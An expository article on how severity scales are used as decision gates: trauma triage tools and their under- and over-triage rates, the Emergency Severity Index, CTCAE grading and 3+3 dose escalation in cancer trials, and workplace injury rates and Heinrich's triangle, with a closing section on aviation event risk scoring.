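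Some studies divide by other totals, which can greatly change the rates. In Ontario, 28,494 people with minor injuries went directly to a trauma centre. They made up 52.9% of everyone who arrived there directly, but only 12.3% of people with minor injuries. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* covers a Swedish gate that decides when a hospital calls its full trauma team. Under the old criteria, the hospital did not call the full team for 50 severely injured patients. They were 53.8% of the severely injured, but 4.8% of all patients who did not get the full team. The American College of Surgeons recommends under-triage below 5%, so the old criteria meet that target if the second rate is used and miss it by a wide margin if the first is used.

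The table uses the usual definitions for both of these gates and for a Norwegian one, from *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*:

| Gate | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario: going directly to a trauma centre | 63.5% | 52.9% |
| Sweden: calling the full trauma team, old criteria | 53.8% | 71.3% |
| Norway: meeting the criteria for a trauma team | 11.5% | 81.1% |

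The Norwegian figures show how many patients met the written criteria. The Ontario figures show where patients went, and probably include people who made their own way to hospital and people who lived too far from a trauma centre. They therefore describe the whole system and provide little evidence of how good the criteria were. Tillmann and colleagues also counted anyone who died within 24 hours as severely injured, because doctors may not have had time to find all the injuries, so the outcome determined the severity rating for those patients.

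Under-triage fell by about 15% when Ontario's new criteria took full effect, after allowing for changes in the mix of patients, but it then rose by 2.4% a year. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that crews gradually went back to relying on their own sense of who looked badly hurt, but they could not check this because they had no access to the crews' notes.

Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, tested the criteria separately from the crews. They applied 22 triage tools to English ambulance records and ignored where each patient had actually gone. Their main standard was an expert definition of injuries that would benefit from rapid care at a major trauma centre, which 3.1% of injured patients met. For four of the tools, no alternative offered both higher sensitivity and higher specificity (the share of harmless cases that a gate lets through). Applying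 their error rates to 1,000 injured patients, 31 of whom need a trauma centre, gives:

| Tool | Found | Missed | Sent needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma Score | 3 | 28 | 10 |
| MATTS specific | 11 | 20 | 48 |
| MATTS balanced | 18 | 13 | 126 |
| MATTS sensitive | 22 | 9 | 233 |

Moving from the "specific" tool to the "balanced" one adds about 12 needless journeys for each additional patient found. Moving from the "balanced" tool to the "sensitive" one adds about 25 for each additional patient. Even the "sensitive" tool has a sensitivity of only 72%, below the 95% the American College of Surgeons recommends. Fuller and colleagues note that economic studies consistently favour fewer needless journeys over higher sensitivity.

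Pollanen's formula explains why over-triage is so high. At a base rate of 3.1%, sensitivity would have to be about 31 times the false-positive rate for half of the selected patients to need a trauma centre. The best of these four tools reaches a ratio of about 10, and it does so by missing nine in ten of the patients who need a trauma centre.

### Severity and need

A more basic objection is that the ISS measures how badly hurt someone is, while the crew has to decide who needs fast, specialised care. *Clinical scoring system to identify high-acuity patients* (Challen, 2014) gives the example of a young man with a testicular tumour. He has much to gain from treatment, but it makes no difference whether an emergency doctor sees him after one hour or six. A patient with an unsurvivable burn has the most severe injury possible but cannot be saved. Someone whose airway is swelling shut from an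 allergic reaction may recover completely if help comes within minutes.

Data on injured patients show how far severity and need can differ. Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021), in *The BCD Triage Sieve outperforms all existing major incident triage tools*, examined 195,709 people aged 16 and over in the national trauma registry for England and Wales. They classed patients as priority 1 if they had received one of a fixed list of urgent treatments, such as a breathing tube within four hours of reaching hospital or a chest drain within two. Their figures give this table:

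| | Priority 1 | Not priority 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS above 15 | 15,058 | 47,344 | 62,402 |
| ISS of 15 or less | 7,086 | 126,221 | 133,307 |
| Total | 22,144 | 173,565 | 195,709 |

Only 24% of the severely injured patients were priority 1, and a third of the priority 1 patients were not severely injured by this measure. The ISS already uses a full diagnosis, so better information at the roadside would not remove this mismatch. Most of the 2,161 patients classed as dead or beyond saving also had scores well above 15 but do not count as priority 1.

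Parouei, Krüsemann and colleagues (2026), in *Early discharges in severely injured patients by ISS score*, found that 1,454 of 37,626 patients in the Netherlands with an ISS of 16 or more (3.9%) went home from hospital within 48 hours. The most common severe injury among these early-discharged patients was a small or medium bleed inside the skull, which is enough on its own to give a score of 16. Some may have had little need for a trauma centre, but many had vague injury codes, so their scores may have been wrong.

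Using a different standard does not always change the conclusion about a gate. Fuller and colleagues identified the same four tools when they used an ISS of 16 or more instead of their expert definition. *Priority accuracy by dispatch centers and Emergency Medical Services professionals* reports that Dutch ambulance crews' urgency ratings had a sensitivity of 74.5% against early use of critical resources and 71.5% against the ISS. But two standards can give similar averages while disagreeing about many individual patients. The ISS may therefore be adequate for comparing existing tools, but it is a poor basis for saying that a crew made the wrong choice for a particular patient.

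### Separate scores for death and benefit

Challen, Bradburn and Goodacre (2015), in *Development and validation of a score to identify in the Emergency Department*, directly tested the difference between severity and urgency. They studied adults who were brought to a Sheffield hospital by ambulance and then admitted or died, excluding trauma cases. They used data from 2,437 patients to develop a score for the risk of death within seven days. They also reviewed the notes of 398 of these patients to develop a score for potential to benefit from urgent treatment.

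They counted two groups as having had the potential to benefit. One consisted of patients who survived after a potentially life-saving treatment. The other consisted of patients who died without an early decision to withhold resuscitation, and whose deaths might therefore have been preventable. The two scores ended up with different ingredients:

| | Risk of death | Potential to benefit |
|---|---|---|
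| Used in both scores | Level of consciousness | Level of consciousness |
| Used in one score only | Age, breathing rate, diastolic blood pressure, oxygen level, temperature, lung disease | Pulse, systolic blood pressure |
| AUC in the original patients | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| AUC in later patients at the same hospital | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Age and lung disease helped predict who would die, but not who could be helped. Prioritizing patients by risk of death would therefore move some old and chronically ill patients up the queue even when faster treatment makes little difference to them. This is compatible with Sharma and Wilder's finding that people at higher risk often gain more on average, since reduced consciousness raised the scores for both risk and benefit.

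The evidence for the benefit score is limited. Only 84 of the 398 patients counted as having the potential to benefit, which may have been too few to detect the effect of a factor such as age. Of those 84, 79 counted because they had received a treatment on the list and survived. The researchers did not judge whether the treatment had helped, so the score partly predicts whether doctors will give a listed treatment.

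Challen's thesis also tested existing scores on later patients. The scores' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 for death, but only from 0.56 to 0.68 for potential to benefit. Challen's own bedside score for benefit was only slightly better, at 0.69. The results suggest that scores for death lose accuracy when staff use them to judge urgency, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has found a good replacement.

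### Life-saving treatment as the standard

Malik and colleagues used their list of urgent treatments to compare ten tools for major incidents, such as bombings, in which casualties outnumber the crews who can treat them. These tools have to be quick. The British military's BCD Triage Sieve, for example, asks about severe bleeding, walking, breathing, response to a voice, breathing rate and heart rate. The table shows four of the ten:

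| Tool | Sensitivity, ages 16–64 | Over-triage, ages 16–64 | Sensitivity, 65 and over | Over-triage, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCD Triage Sieve (British military) | 70.4% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| MSTART (American) | 57.2% | 48.9% | 48.6% | 78.2% |
| NARU Triage Sieve (British ambulances) | 44.9% | 56.4% | 33.2% | 82.5% |
| CareFlight (Australian) | 43.3% | 45.2% | 33.5% | 74.7% |

Malik and colleagues recommended the BCD Triage Sieve because it missed the fewest priority 1 patients. MSTART ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.731 against 0.680 in the younger group, and gave far fewer false alarms. False alarms, or over-triage, can also lead to deaths when hospitals are overwhelmed. Malik and colleagues cite a study of 220 bombings in which death rates among the critically injured rose with over-triage. The recommendation therefore depends partly on how many false alarms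 the hospitals can handle.

Counting treatments has an advantage over counting deaths, because flagging a patient still counts as correct if prompt treatment saves them. But treatment records show only what doctors did. Of the 13,601 deaths in the registry data, 8,618 were among patients classed as priority 2, meaning they had received none of the listed treatments in time. Many were probably frail people whom no urgent treatment would have saved. Others may have needed a treatment that nobody gave them, and this standard would mark a tool wrong for flagging them.

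*Triage in major incidents* (Xu, Malik and colleagues, 2023) used machine learning on the same registry to look for better triage tools. The simplest new tool uses whether the casualty can breathe unaided, whether the chest is injured, and the casualty's mental status. It identified 73.0% of priority 1 patients, compared with 68.2% for the BCD Triage Sieve.

However, two of the three inputs used information from after the triage decision. The registry does not record whether casualties were breathing at the scene, so Xu and colleagues assumed that anyone given advanced airway treatment there was not breathing. That treatment also makes a patient priority 1, so this input partly contains the outcome the tool is meant to predict. They took chest injuries from the hospital's diagnosis, which a crew would not have. The tool might perform noticeably worse at a real incident than it did in the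 study. Malik and colleagues made the same assumption about breathing, so their results probably overstate the accuracy of the older tools too.

### A scale made for the waiting room

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a five-level scale that nurses use when a patient arrives. More than 70% of American emergency departments have used it. The nurse works through three questions:

1. Does the patient need life-saving treatment immediately? If so, the patient is level 1.
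2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many types of resource will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3, although worrying vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

The last question is mainly a forecast of workload rather than severity. Blood tests count as one type of resource however many the doctor orders, while tablets and splints do not count. A patient with a routine complaint can be level 3 because they need both a scan and a blood test.

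*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) checked the ratings in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California from 2016 to 2020. It estimated that nurses over-triaged patients in 28.9% of visits and under-triaged them in 3.3%, a total of 32.2% mistriaged. The low under-triage figure is misleading on its own because it is a share of all visits. Among patients who went on to receive a critical treatment, nurses had placed only 65.9% in levels 1 and 2, the most urgent levels.

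Nurses also placed 16.6% of the other patients in the top two levels. These rates and the number of patients at each level imply that about 3% of all patients and about 11% of those in levels 1 and 2 received a critical treatment. Level 2 exists for patients who might be in danger, so a figure as low as 11% is not necessarily a fault. Sax and colleagues counted a level 2 patient as over-triaged only if the patient used fewer than two types of resource.

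All these figures depend on what happened after triage. A level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if staff later gave a critical drug. In 11,984 under-triaged visits, that drug was concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar fell in the waiting room, level 3 may have been a reasonable choice on arrival, but the visit still counts as mistriage. The standard therefore has some outcome bias, because it assumes that a nurse could have known exactly what care each patient would need. The 32.2% figure is how often triage differed from what a nurse with perfect foresight would have chosen, not how often nurses made avoidable mistakes.

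Doctors' habits affect the result too. Sax and colleagues cite research showing that one emergency doctor can use twice as many resources as another. The same level 3 patient could count as correctly triaged if the doctor orders two types of test, or over-triaged if the doctor orders none. A high rating might also prompt a doctor to order more tests, which would make the rating look correct.

To check the method, pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 medical records without seeing its classifications, and the method matched their judgement 96% of the time. This shows that a computer can apply the definitions much as a clinician would, but it does not show that a nurse with only a few minutes and no test results could have done better.

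Differences between groups are more informative than the overall rate because every patient was judged by the same standard. Under-triage varied threefold between hospitals. After adjustment for age, illness, vital signs and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than white patients. Unless doctors also treated these groups differently later, these differences suggest that some of the error comes from nurses' judgement and that better training or clearer rules could reduce it. A newer version of the index, released in 2023, addresses bias directly, but these results cannot show whether it works.

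### Patients who came to no harm

Triage researchers have an advantage over people who study incident reports because they also have records of patients for whom nothing went wrong. The Californian data, for example, include people who used no resources and went home. Fuller and colleagues had too many injured patients to examine every record by hand, so they included everyone who met their definition of serious injury and a random sample of the rest. They then gave the sampled patients extra weight to represent those left out. This produced a base rate of 3.1%, which is needed to calculate how many needless journeys each tool would cause.

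They also define the outcome in advance. Registrars may make coding errors, but whether a patient received a breathing tube within four hours is less a matter of opinion than whether a mislabelled specimen caused "moderate" or "severe" harm. The Korean nurses in Lee and colleagues' study were very divided over the specimen.

A third strength is external validation, which means testing a tool on patients from a different setting than the one it was developed in. Xu and colleagues tested a four-input version of their tool on 5,956 British military patients, mostly young men with blast or gunshot wounds. Its sensitivity was 97.6%, up from 77.9% among the mainly older, civilian patients in the registry, but its AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.778. An organisation that adopted the tool based on results from only one of these groups could have badly misjudged how many patients it would miss.

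A triage tool's earlier performance may also not hold up in new data. *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool* (Vassallo, Smith and Wallis, 2017) described the MPTT as the most sensitive tool available for both military and civilian patients. When Malik and colleagues tested the MPTT, it identified only half of the priority 1 patients aged 16 to 64, and its AUC of 0.545 was barely better than chance. Differences in the patients or in the definition of priority 1 may explain some of the gap.

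The British trauma registry, though large, covers only patients who stayed in hospital for more than 72 hours, went to intensive care or died. Malik and colleagues therefore had nobody in the lowest priority category and had to assume that no patient could walk. Most of the tools begin by setting aside casualties who can walk, so the comparison could not test that step. The findings still contributed to the withdrawal of the existing British tools and a recommendation that NHS crews use a civilian version of the BCD Triage Sieve for adults and children, according to *Determining the optimal method of triage for the UK major incident setting*.

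## Side-effect grades as the gate to the next drug dose

Early cancer trials use a severity scale as a gate more directly than triage does. Doctors grade the side effects in patients who have taken a new drug, and those grades determine whether the next patients may take a higher dose. Later trials usually grade side effects on the same scale, so researchers can compare the early dosing decisions with the same kind of harm in a larger group.

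The scale is the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). An adverse event is any unfavourable sign, symptom or disease that appears around the time of a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. The latest version, the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025), is a vocabulary for reporting these events, with five general grades:

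| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, with no need for treatment |
| 2 | Moderate, needing minor treatment or limiting tasks such as cooking and shopping |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening, needing a hospital stay or limiting self-care such as bathing |
| 4 | Life-threatening, needing urgent treatment |
| 5 | Death |

Many events also have their own criteria. For example, anaemia with haemoglobin between 8 and 10 grams per decilitre of blood is grade 2, and anything lower is at least grade 3.

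### What counts as too toxic

Researchers turn these grades into a gate by defining a dose-limiting toxicity in the trial's protocol, the plan they write in advance. A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect, presumably caused by the drug, that is bad enough to count against raising the dose. The definition varies by trial, but it usually means a side effect of grade 3 or higher during the first cycle of treatment, which often lasts about four weeks.

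*Phase I study of vemurafenib in children*, a trial in young patients with brain tumours, shows how far a protocol can depart from the raw grades. At first, any drug-related grade 3 or 4 side effect that didn't affect the blood counted as dose-limiting if it occurred within 28 days. The researchers later excluded grade 3 rash, diarrhoea, infection, fever and sensitivity to light if treatment brought the problem down to grade 2 or lower within a week, because the manufacturer's other trials had shown that doctors could manage these effects. A grade 2 side effect could also count if it lasted more than a week and was bad enough that doctors had to interrupt treatment or reduce the dose. A brief grade 3 fever may therefore be a poor reason to give the next child less of the drug, even though it is still recorded as severe.

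### The 3+3 design

Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, found that about 74% of the dose-raising trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022 used a method called 3+3. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, set out its rules:

1. Three patients take a starting dose that animal tests suggest is safe.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients take the next dose up.
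3. If one of them does, three more patients take the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of the additional three has a dose-limiting toxicity.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the trial stops raising the dose. Researchers normally recommend the dose below for later trials.

The researchers fix the doses in advance. Traditionally the first step doubles the dose, and later steps raise it by 67%, 50%, 40% and so on. A trial that starts at 10 mg might go like this:

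| Group | Dose | Dose-limiting toxicities | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mg | 0 of 3 | Go up to 20 mg |
| 2 | 20 mg | 1 of 3 | Treat three more at 20 mg |
| 3 | 20 mg | 0 of 3 (1 of 6 at this dose) | Go up to 33 mg |
| 4 | 33 mg | 1 of 3 | Treat three more at 33 mg |
| 5 | 33 mg | 1 of 3 (2 of 6 at this dose) | Stop and recommend 20 mg |

In American usage, 20 mg is the maximum tolerated dose. In European and Japanese trials, the term often means the dose that failed, here 33 mg, but the recommended dose would still be 20 mg.

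Unlike hospital incident scales, this gate also uses a rough probability of harm, based on how many of the patients who took the drug were affected. That count comes from the current dose, but the decision exposes people to the next one. The rule relies on the assumption that toxicity rises with dose and includes no estimate of how steeply.

### The chance of passing a toxic dose

Suppose the true probability of a dose-limiting toxicity at some dose is $p$. A trial can move up from that dose in two ways: none of the first three patients is affected, or one of them is and none of the next three is. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) adds the two probabilities:

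$$P(\text{escalate}) = (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \times (1-p)^3$$

At a true rate of 30%, the first term is 0.343 and the second is 0.151, so the trial has a 49% chance of moving on to a higher dose. The same formula gives these chances at other rates:

| True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | Chance of escalating |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |
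| 70% | 3% |

The rule works well for distinguishing a very safe dose from a very toxic one, but much less well for distinguishing a 20% toxicity rate from a 40% rate, even though most trials aim for a rate between 20% and 33%.

Errors also build up over several doses. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016), in *AplusB*, worked through a trial with four doses whose true rates of harm were 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%. The trial had a 50% chance of recommending the second dose, which is more cautious than necessary if a rate of 33% is acceptable. But the formula also implies that about 38% of such trials would give the fourth dose to at least three patients.

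The main reason is that six patients are too few. If one of six has a dose-limiting toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.4% to 64%. *A Phase 1 Trial of Fimepinostat in Children and Adolescents* reported that result at the third dose of an experimental drug, and the researchers provisionally recommended that dose. They then gave it to more patients, but the first three all had dose-limiting toxicities, so the researchers went back to the second dose. Across both groups, four of nine patients had dose-limiting toxicities, or about 44%. If that was the true rate, the 3+3 rule would still have passed the dose about one time in four.

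Statisticians have developed better rules, such as the continual reassessment method, which starts with a target rate of toxicity, fits a curve to the results from every dose so far, and updates the curve as new results come in. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, found that more than 60% of newly published designs were of this general type. Yet Li and colleagues found that only about 10% of trials used one, and they list lack of time, funding and statistical help among the obstacles. Fitting a curve would reduce the errors that come from ignoring results at other doses, but it would still depend on which side effects doctors record and how they grade them.

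### How closely graders agree

Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, tested how well observers agreed on severity grades in four neonatal intensive care units in Belgium, Canada, Japan and the United States. Two observers at each unit independently graded events within 72 hours after they were identified, with access to the baby and the full medical record. They graded 120 events using the general CTCAE table. After 30 minutes of training, they graded another 120 using a scale for newborns, which has specific criteria for 35 common events and a general table for the rest.

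The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which can be read much like weighted kappa:

| Events | General CTCAE table | Newborn scale |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Those with specific criteria in the newborn scale | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Those without specific criteria | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The new scale helped where it gave specific criteria, such as whether a baby who had stopped breathing needed stimulation, extra oxygen or a breathing tube. Where its wording was general, observers chose the same grade slightly more often than before (19 of 34 events, up from 17 of 35), but more of their disagreements were two grades apart. These events were few, and the two phases covered different events, so the fall in the agreement score to 0.32 may exaggerate the problem. The overall figures may overstate the scales' reliability, since each pair of observers worked in the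 same unit and may have shared habits.

Salaets and colleagues cite similar results for some specific CTCAE criteria in adults with cancer, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.71. For most CTCAE criteria, they found no published evidence of reliability. A new drug may also cause a side effect that has no entry of its own, so doctors have to grade it using the general wording.

With three to six patients at each dose, disagreement over whether a side effect is grade 2 or grade 3 can change the decision. Suppose 40% of patients at some dose have a grade 3 side effect, but doctors record a quarter of these as grade 2. The recorded rate falls to 30%, and the chance of escalating the dose rises from 31% to 49%.

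### Whether the recommended doses held up

Records for 61 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1990 and 2012 can be used to test this gate. In 62 of 85 matched trials (73%), the later dose was within 20% of the one recommended by the first trial. The first trials had also reported 374 of the 530 clinically relevant side effects in later trials (about 70%). First trials with more patients, up to about 60, reported a larger share of them. Among 28,505 patients in the later trials, 1.41% died from the effects of the drug.

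This is a better record than most severity scales have, but the 73% is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies typically carried the maximum tolerated dose, or one close to it, straight into later trials, so a dose could stay the same because nobody had tested a lower one. The records also cover only approved drugs, so they omit any that companies abandoned because the first trial's dose proved too toxic. Describing a side effect once in a first trial is also easier than predicting how many patients will have it.

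For targeted drugs, which act on a particular molecular pathway in the cancer, the odds that the later dose would be within 20% of the recommended one were only about a fifth as high as for other types.

### Harm that comes after the first cycle

Traditional chemotherapy kills dividing cells, and its side effects tend to be severe and early. Its harm and benefit both rise steeply with dose. A gate based on severe side effects in the first month suits such drugs fairly well. But patients may take a targeted drug for months or years, and its side effects are more often mild and persistent.

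For *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities* (2014), Postel-Vinay, Collette and colleagues collected data on 2,084 patients from 54 early trials of targeted drugs, as part of the DLT-TARGETT project. They counted 936 severe side effects (grade 3 or higher) in the first cycle and 1,087 in the next five cycles. For 18.6% of patients, the first severe side effect came after the first cycle, too late to count in the usual decision about the next dose. An earlier study at two hospitals, described in *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity*, also found that more than half of severe side effects came after the first cycle.

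The first cycle is still a reasonable one to watch, since it had nearly as many severe side effects as the next five cycles combined. But Le Tourneau and colleagues point out that most patients with advanced cancer do not stay in early trials for long, so the count for later cycles probably understates the harm to people who keep taking the drug.

The gate also misses milder problems within the first cycle. In the DLT-TARGETT data, 15% of patients received less than 75% of the planned amount of the drug in that cycle, but only 9.1% of them had a dose-limiting toxicity. Postel-Vinay and colleagues recommend using data from every cycle to choose a dose at which patients can take more than 75% of the planned amount. A month of grade 2 diarrhoea would then count if it made patients skip their tablets.

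Larger trials suggest that such problems are common. *Are Doses and Schedules of Small-Molecule Targeted Anticancer Drugs Recommended by Phase I Studies Realistic?* reviewed late-stage trials of approved drugs and found that 45% of patients taking small-molecule targeted drugs needed a change of dose because of side effects. A rate this high suggests that many starting doses were too high, although some patients may need a lower dose even when the starting dose is right for others.

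The gate works even less well for checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. *Lessons From the Development of the Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Oncology* reports that their immune side effects mostly appear after the usual four weeks and have no clear relationship with dose. None of the first trials of PD-1 and PD-L1 inhibitors, a major group of these drugs, reached a maximum tolerated dose. The gate therefore gave researchers little help in choosing between doses, and they had to choose on other grounds. The doses in the trials that led to approval ranged from 50% to 400% of those first recommended. In Li and colleagues' review of many kinds of cancer drug, 48% of dose-raising trials never reached a maximum tolerated dose.

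### Project Optimus

In 2021 the FDA launched Project Optimus to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. The agency's final guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), explains that a lower dose of a targeted drug may work about as well as the maximum tolerated dose while causing fewer side effects. A trial that raises the dose until patients cannot tolerate it will not reveal this, because the 3+3 rule does not depend on whether the higher dose works better.

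*Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* describes two drugs that were approved at the highest dose tolerated or tested in their first trials, then studied at lower doses after approval. Regorafenib was approved at 160 mg, but a later randomised trial started patients at 80 mg and raised the dose over the first cycle, which led to a change in American treatment guidelines. Niraparib was approved at 300 mg, and its prescribing information changed after research into 200 mg for some patients.

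The FDA now recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. It recommends looking at how well each dose works, how many patients interrupt or stop treatment, and how patients are affected by persistent grade 1 and 2 side effects. It also suggests asking patients about their symptoms directly. Grades of severe side effects still matter, and the FDA tells companies to set rules in advance for pausing a trial or closing one of its doses if toxicity is too high.

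The guidance is not binding, although the FDA can put a trial on hold if the company has not justified its dose. Comparing doses takes more patients and may delay a drug that people with incurable cancers are waiting for. The FDA argues that a poorly chosen dose will reach many more patients after approval, when a comparison may also be harder to complete. To limit the burden, the FDA does not require these trials to be large enough to prove that one dose is better than another, so researchers may still have to choose between similar doses on limited evidence.

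## Workplace injuries and aviation events scored by what could have happened

Companies that hire contractors for dangerous work often rely on injury counts as small as the three to six patients used to choose the next dose in a cancer trial. Many consider a bid only if the contractor has a low enough recordable injury rate, which depends on the number of past injuries above a severity threshold. In the United States, an injury is recordable if the worker loses consciousness, needs medical treatment beyond first aid, misses work, or has to switch to restricted duties or another job.

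The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) scales the count to 200,000 hours, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

$$\text{TRIR} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

A roofing firm whose 20 full-time workers put in 40,000 hours a year has a recordable injury rate of 0 with no injuries, 5 with one (1 × 200,000 / 40,000), and 10 with two. Each recordable injury adds 5 to the rate, whether it is a cut that needs four stitches or a death.

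Suppose a client rejects every bidder with a rate above 3. The roofing firm, if its long-run rate is 2, should pass, but it will have at least one injury in about 33% of years, and the client will reject it after each of those years. A rival of the same size with a long-run rate of 6 should fail, but it will pass after the roughly 30% of years in which it has no injuries. The gate therefore rejects the rival about 70% of the time and the safer firm about 33% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

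### How much of the rate is luck

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined the rate with data from ten construction companies. Several of the researchers had used it as an outcome measure in earlier work. They first assumed that every hour of work carries the same small chance of injury, independent of other hours. Under that assumption, a firm with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. For the roofing firm with a rate of 5, the same method gives an interval from about 0.9 to 28. If injuries cluster because of a bad crew or a bad month, the uncertainty is greater.

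Injury rates are more precise for larger firms, but not by as much as clients might expect. Hallowell and colleagues compare a company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours with one that had 24 in 6 million. Their rates are 1.4 and 0.8 injuries per 200,000 hours, so the larger company seems nearly twice as safe. But if both were equally safe, the smaller one would still have 7 or more of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours, or a year's work from 150,000 people.

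They then fitted models to 15 years of the companies' monthly records and tested how well past rates predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, which they describe as 96% to 98% random variation. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data. They found no association between the injury rate and deaths.

The calculation about small firms is hard to dispute because it follows from how rare injuries are. The results from company records are less secure. The paper's total of 3.26 trillion hours must be wrong, because it would mean that ten companies employed more than 100 million full-time workers. A rate that fluctuates from month to month can also hide a real difference between two firms that would show up over a decade. Deaths are so much rarer than injuries that ten companies might have had too few to reveal a weak link. Hallowell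 and colleagues still consider the rate useful for comparing whole industries over long periods, but not for choosing a contractor.

A gate also gives contractors a reason to leave injuries unrecorded. *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation*, published by BCSP, an American body that certifies safety professionals, cites a federal evaluation that put the possible error rate in injury reporting as high as 66%. A low recorded injury rate may therefore reflect safe work, luck or poor record-keeping.

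### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that minor injuries give warning of deaths goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American who analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents around 1930. For every major injury he counted 29 minor ones and 300 incidents with no injury, and drew them as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Safety managers took this to mean that the levels occur in a steady ratio and share the same causes. If both were true, preventing cuts and sprains would prevent deaths in proportion.

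Nobody can check Heinrich's original ratio, because his data no longer exist in a form others can examine. Critics also doubt that minor and fatal injuries share the same causes. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former global safety director at General Motors recalls that the exposures that killed workers in the 1980s had nothing to do with sprains and strains. Senior managers resisted this conclusion because they believed that reducing minor injuries towards zero would eliminate deaths.

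Even a stable ratio of minor events to deaths would not by itself show that minor events predict deaths. A town may have 50 bee stings for every drowning, year after year, but preventing stings would not prevent drownings. Using minor events to gate decisions requires evidence that a workplace with more of them goes on to have more deaths than a similar workplace with fewer.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, looked for that evidence in the records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They counted the events at each mine in one year and checked whether anyone died there the next year. Their data included mines that had no incidents at all. The table gives odds ratios, the factor by which each additional event multiplied the odds of a death in the following year:

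| Event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after allowing for hours worked and other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

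Much of the apparent warning came from mine size, because mines with more workers have more injuries of every kind and more deaths. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, the two middle categories, which contain 99% of the non-fatal injuries, had almost no predictive value. This largely reconciles their results with those of Hallowell and colleagues, since a recordable rate counts all injuries together and so obscures the few that are predictive.

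Grading injuries more finely restored some predictive power. After allowing for hours worked, mines whose injuries had led to more than 100 lost or restricted days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines with no such days. Mines with 16 days or fewer were no different from those with none. However, Yorio and Moore chose these cut-offs after trying various groupings on the same data, so the pattern may be weaker in other data. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of the same federal mining databases, also concluded that less severe incidents can predict deaths the next year, with significant caveats.

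The events without injury are the most relevant category for using near misses. Mines have to report events such as explosions, unplanned roof falls and failures of hoisting equipment, but not every slip, so the category already selects for events that could have killed someone. About three quarters of them were roof or rock-face falls. In the year before a death, mines had 1.21 such events per 200,000 hours, nearly seven times the rate of 0.18 before a year without one. The rate of injuries with lost or restricted days was only about twice as high, at 3.62 compared with 1.70.

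Part of that gap may reflect differences between types of mine, which the models did not adjust for, although they did adjust for hours worked. Sand and gravel pits made up nearly half the sample and, unlike underground mines, have no roof to fall. A mine also had only about a 0.3% chance of a death in a given year, so even an odds ratio of 6.63 would raise a typical mine's chance to just 2%. A regulator who closed every mine after a disabling injury would nearly always close one that was not about to have a death, but could reasonably use the same information to decide where to send inspectors.

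### Scoring an event by how close it came

One solution is to score each event by its potential severity. The Veterans Affairs matrix for hospitals does this, but potential severity alone doesn't show how likely a near miss was to end in its worst case. Two aviation schemes account for that likelihood by including what could still have kept the event from becoming an accident.

Aviation Risk Management Solutions, an industry working group, developed Event Risk Classification (ERC) for airlines. *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes the two questions a rater answers. The first is what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident. The second is how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and that accident.

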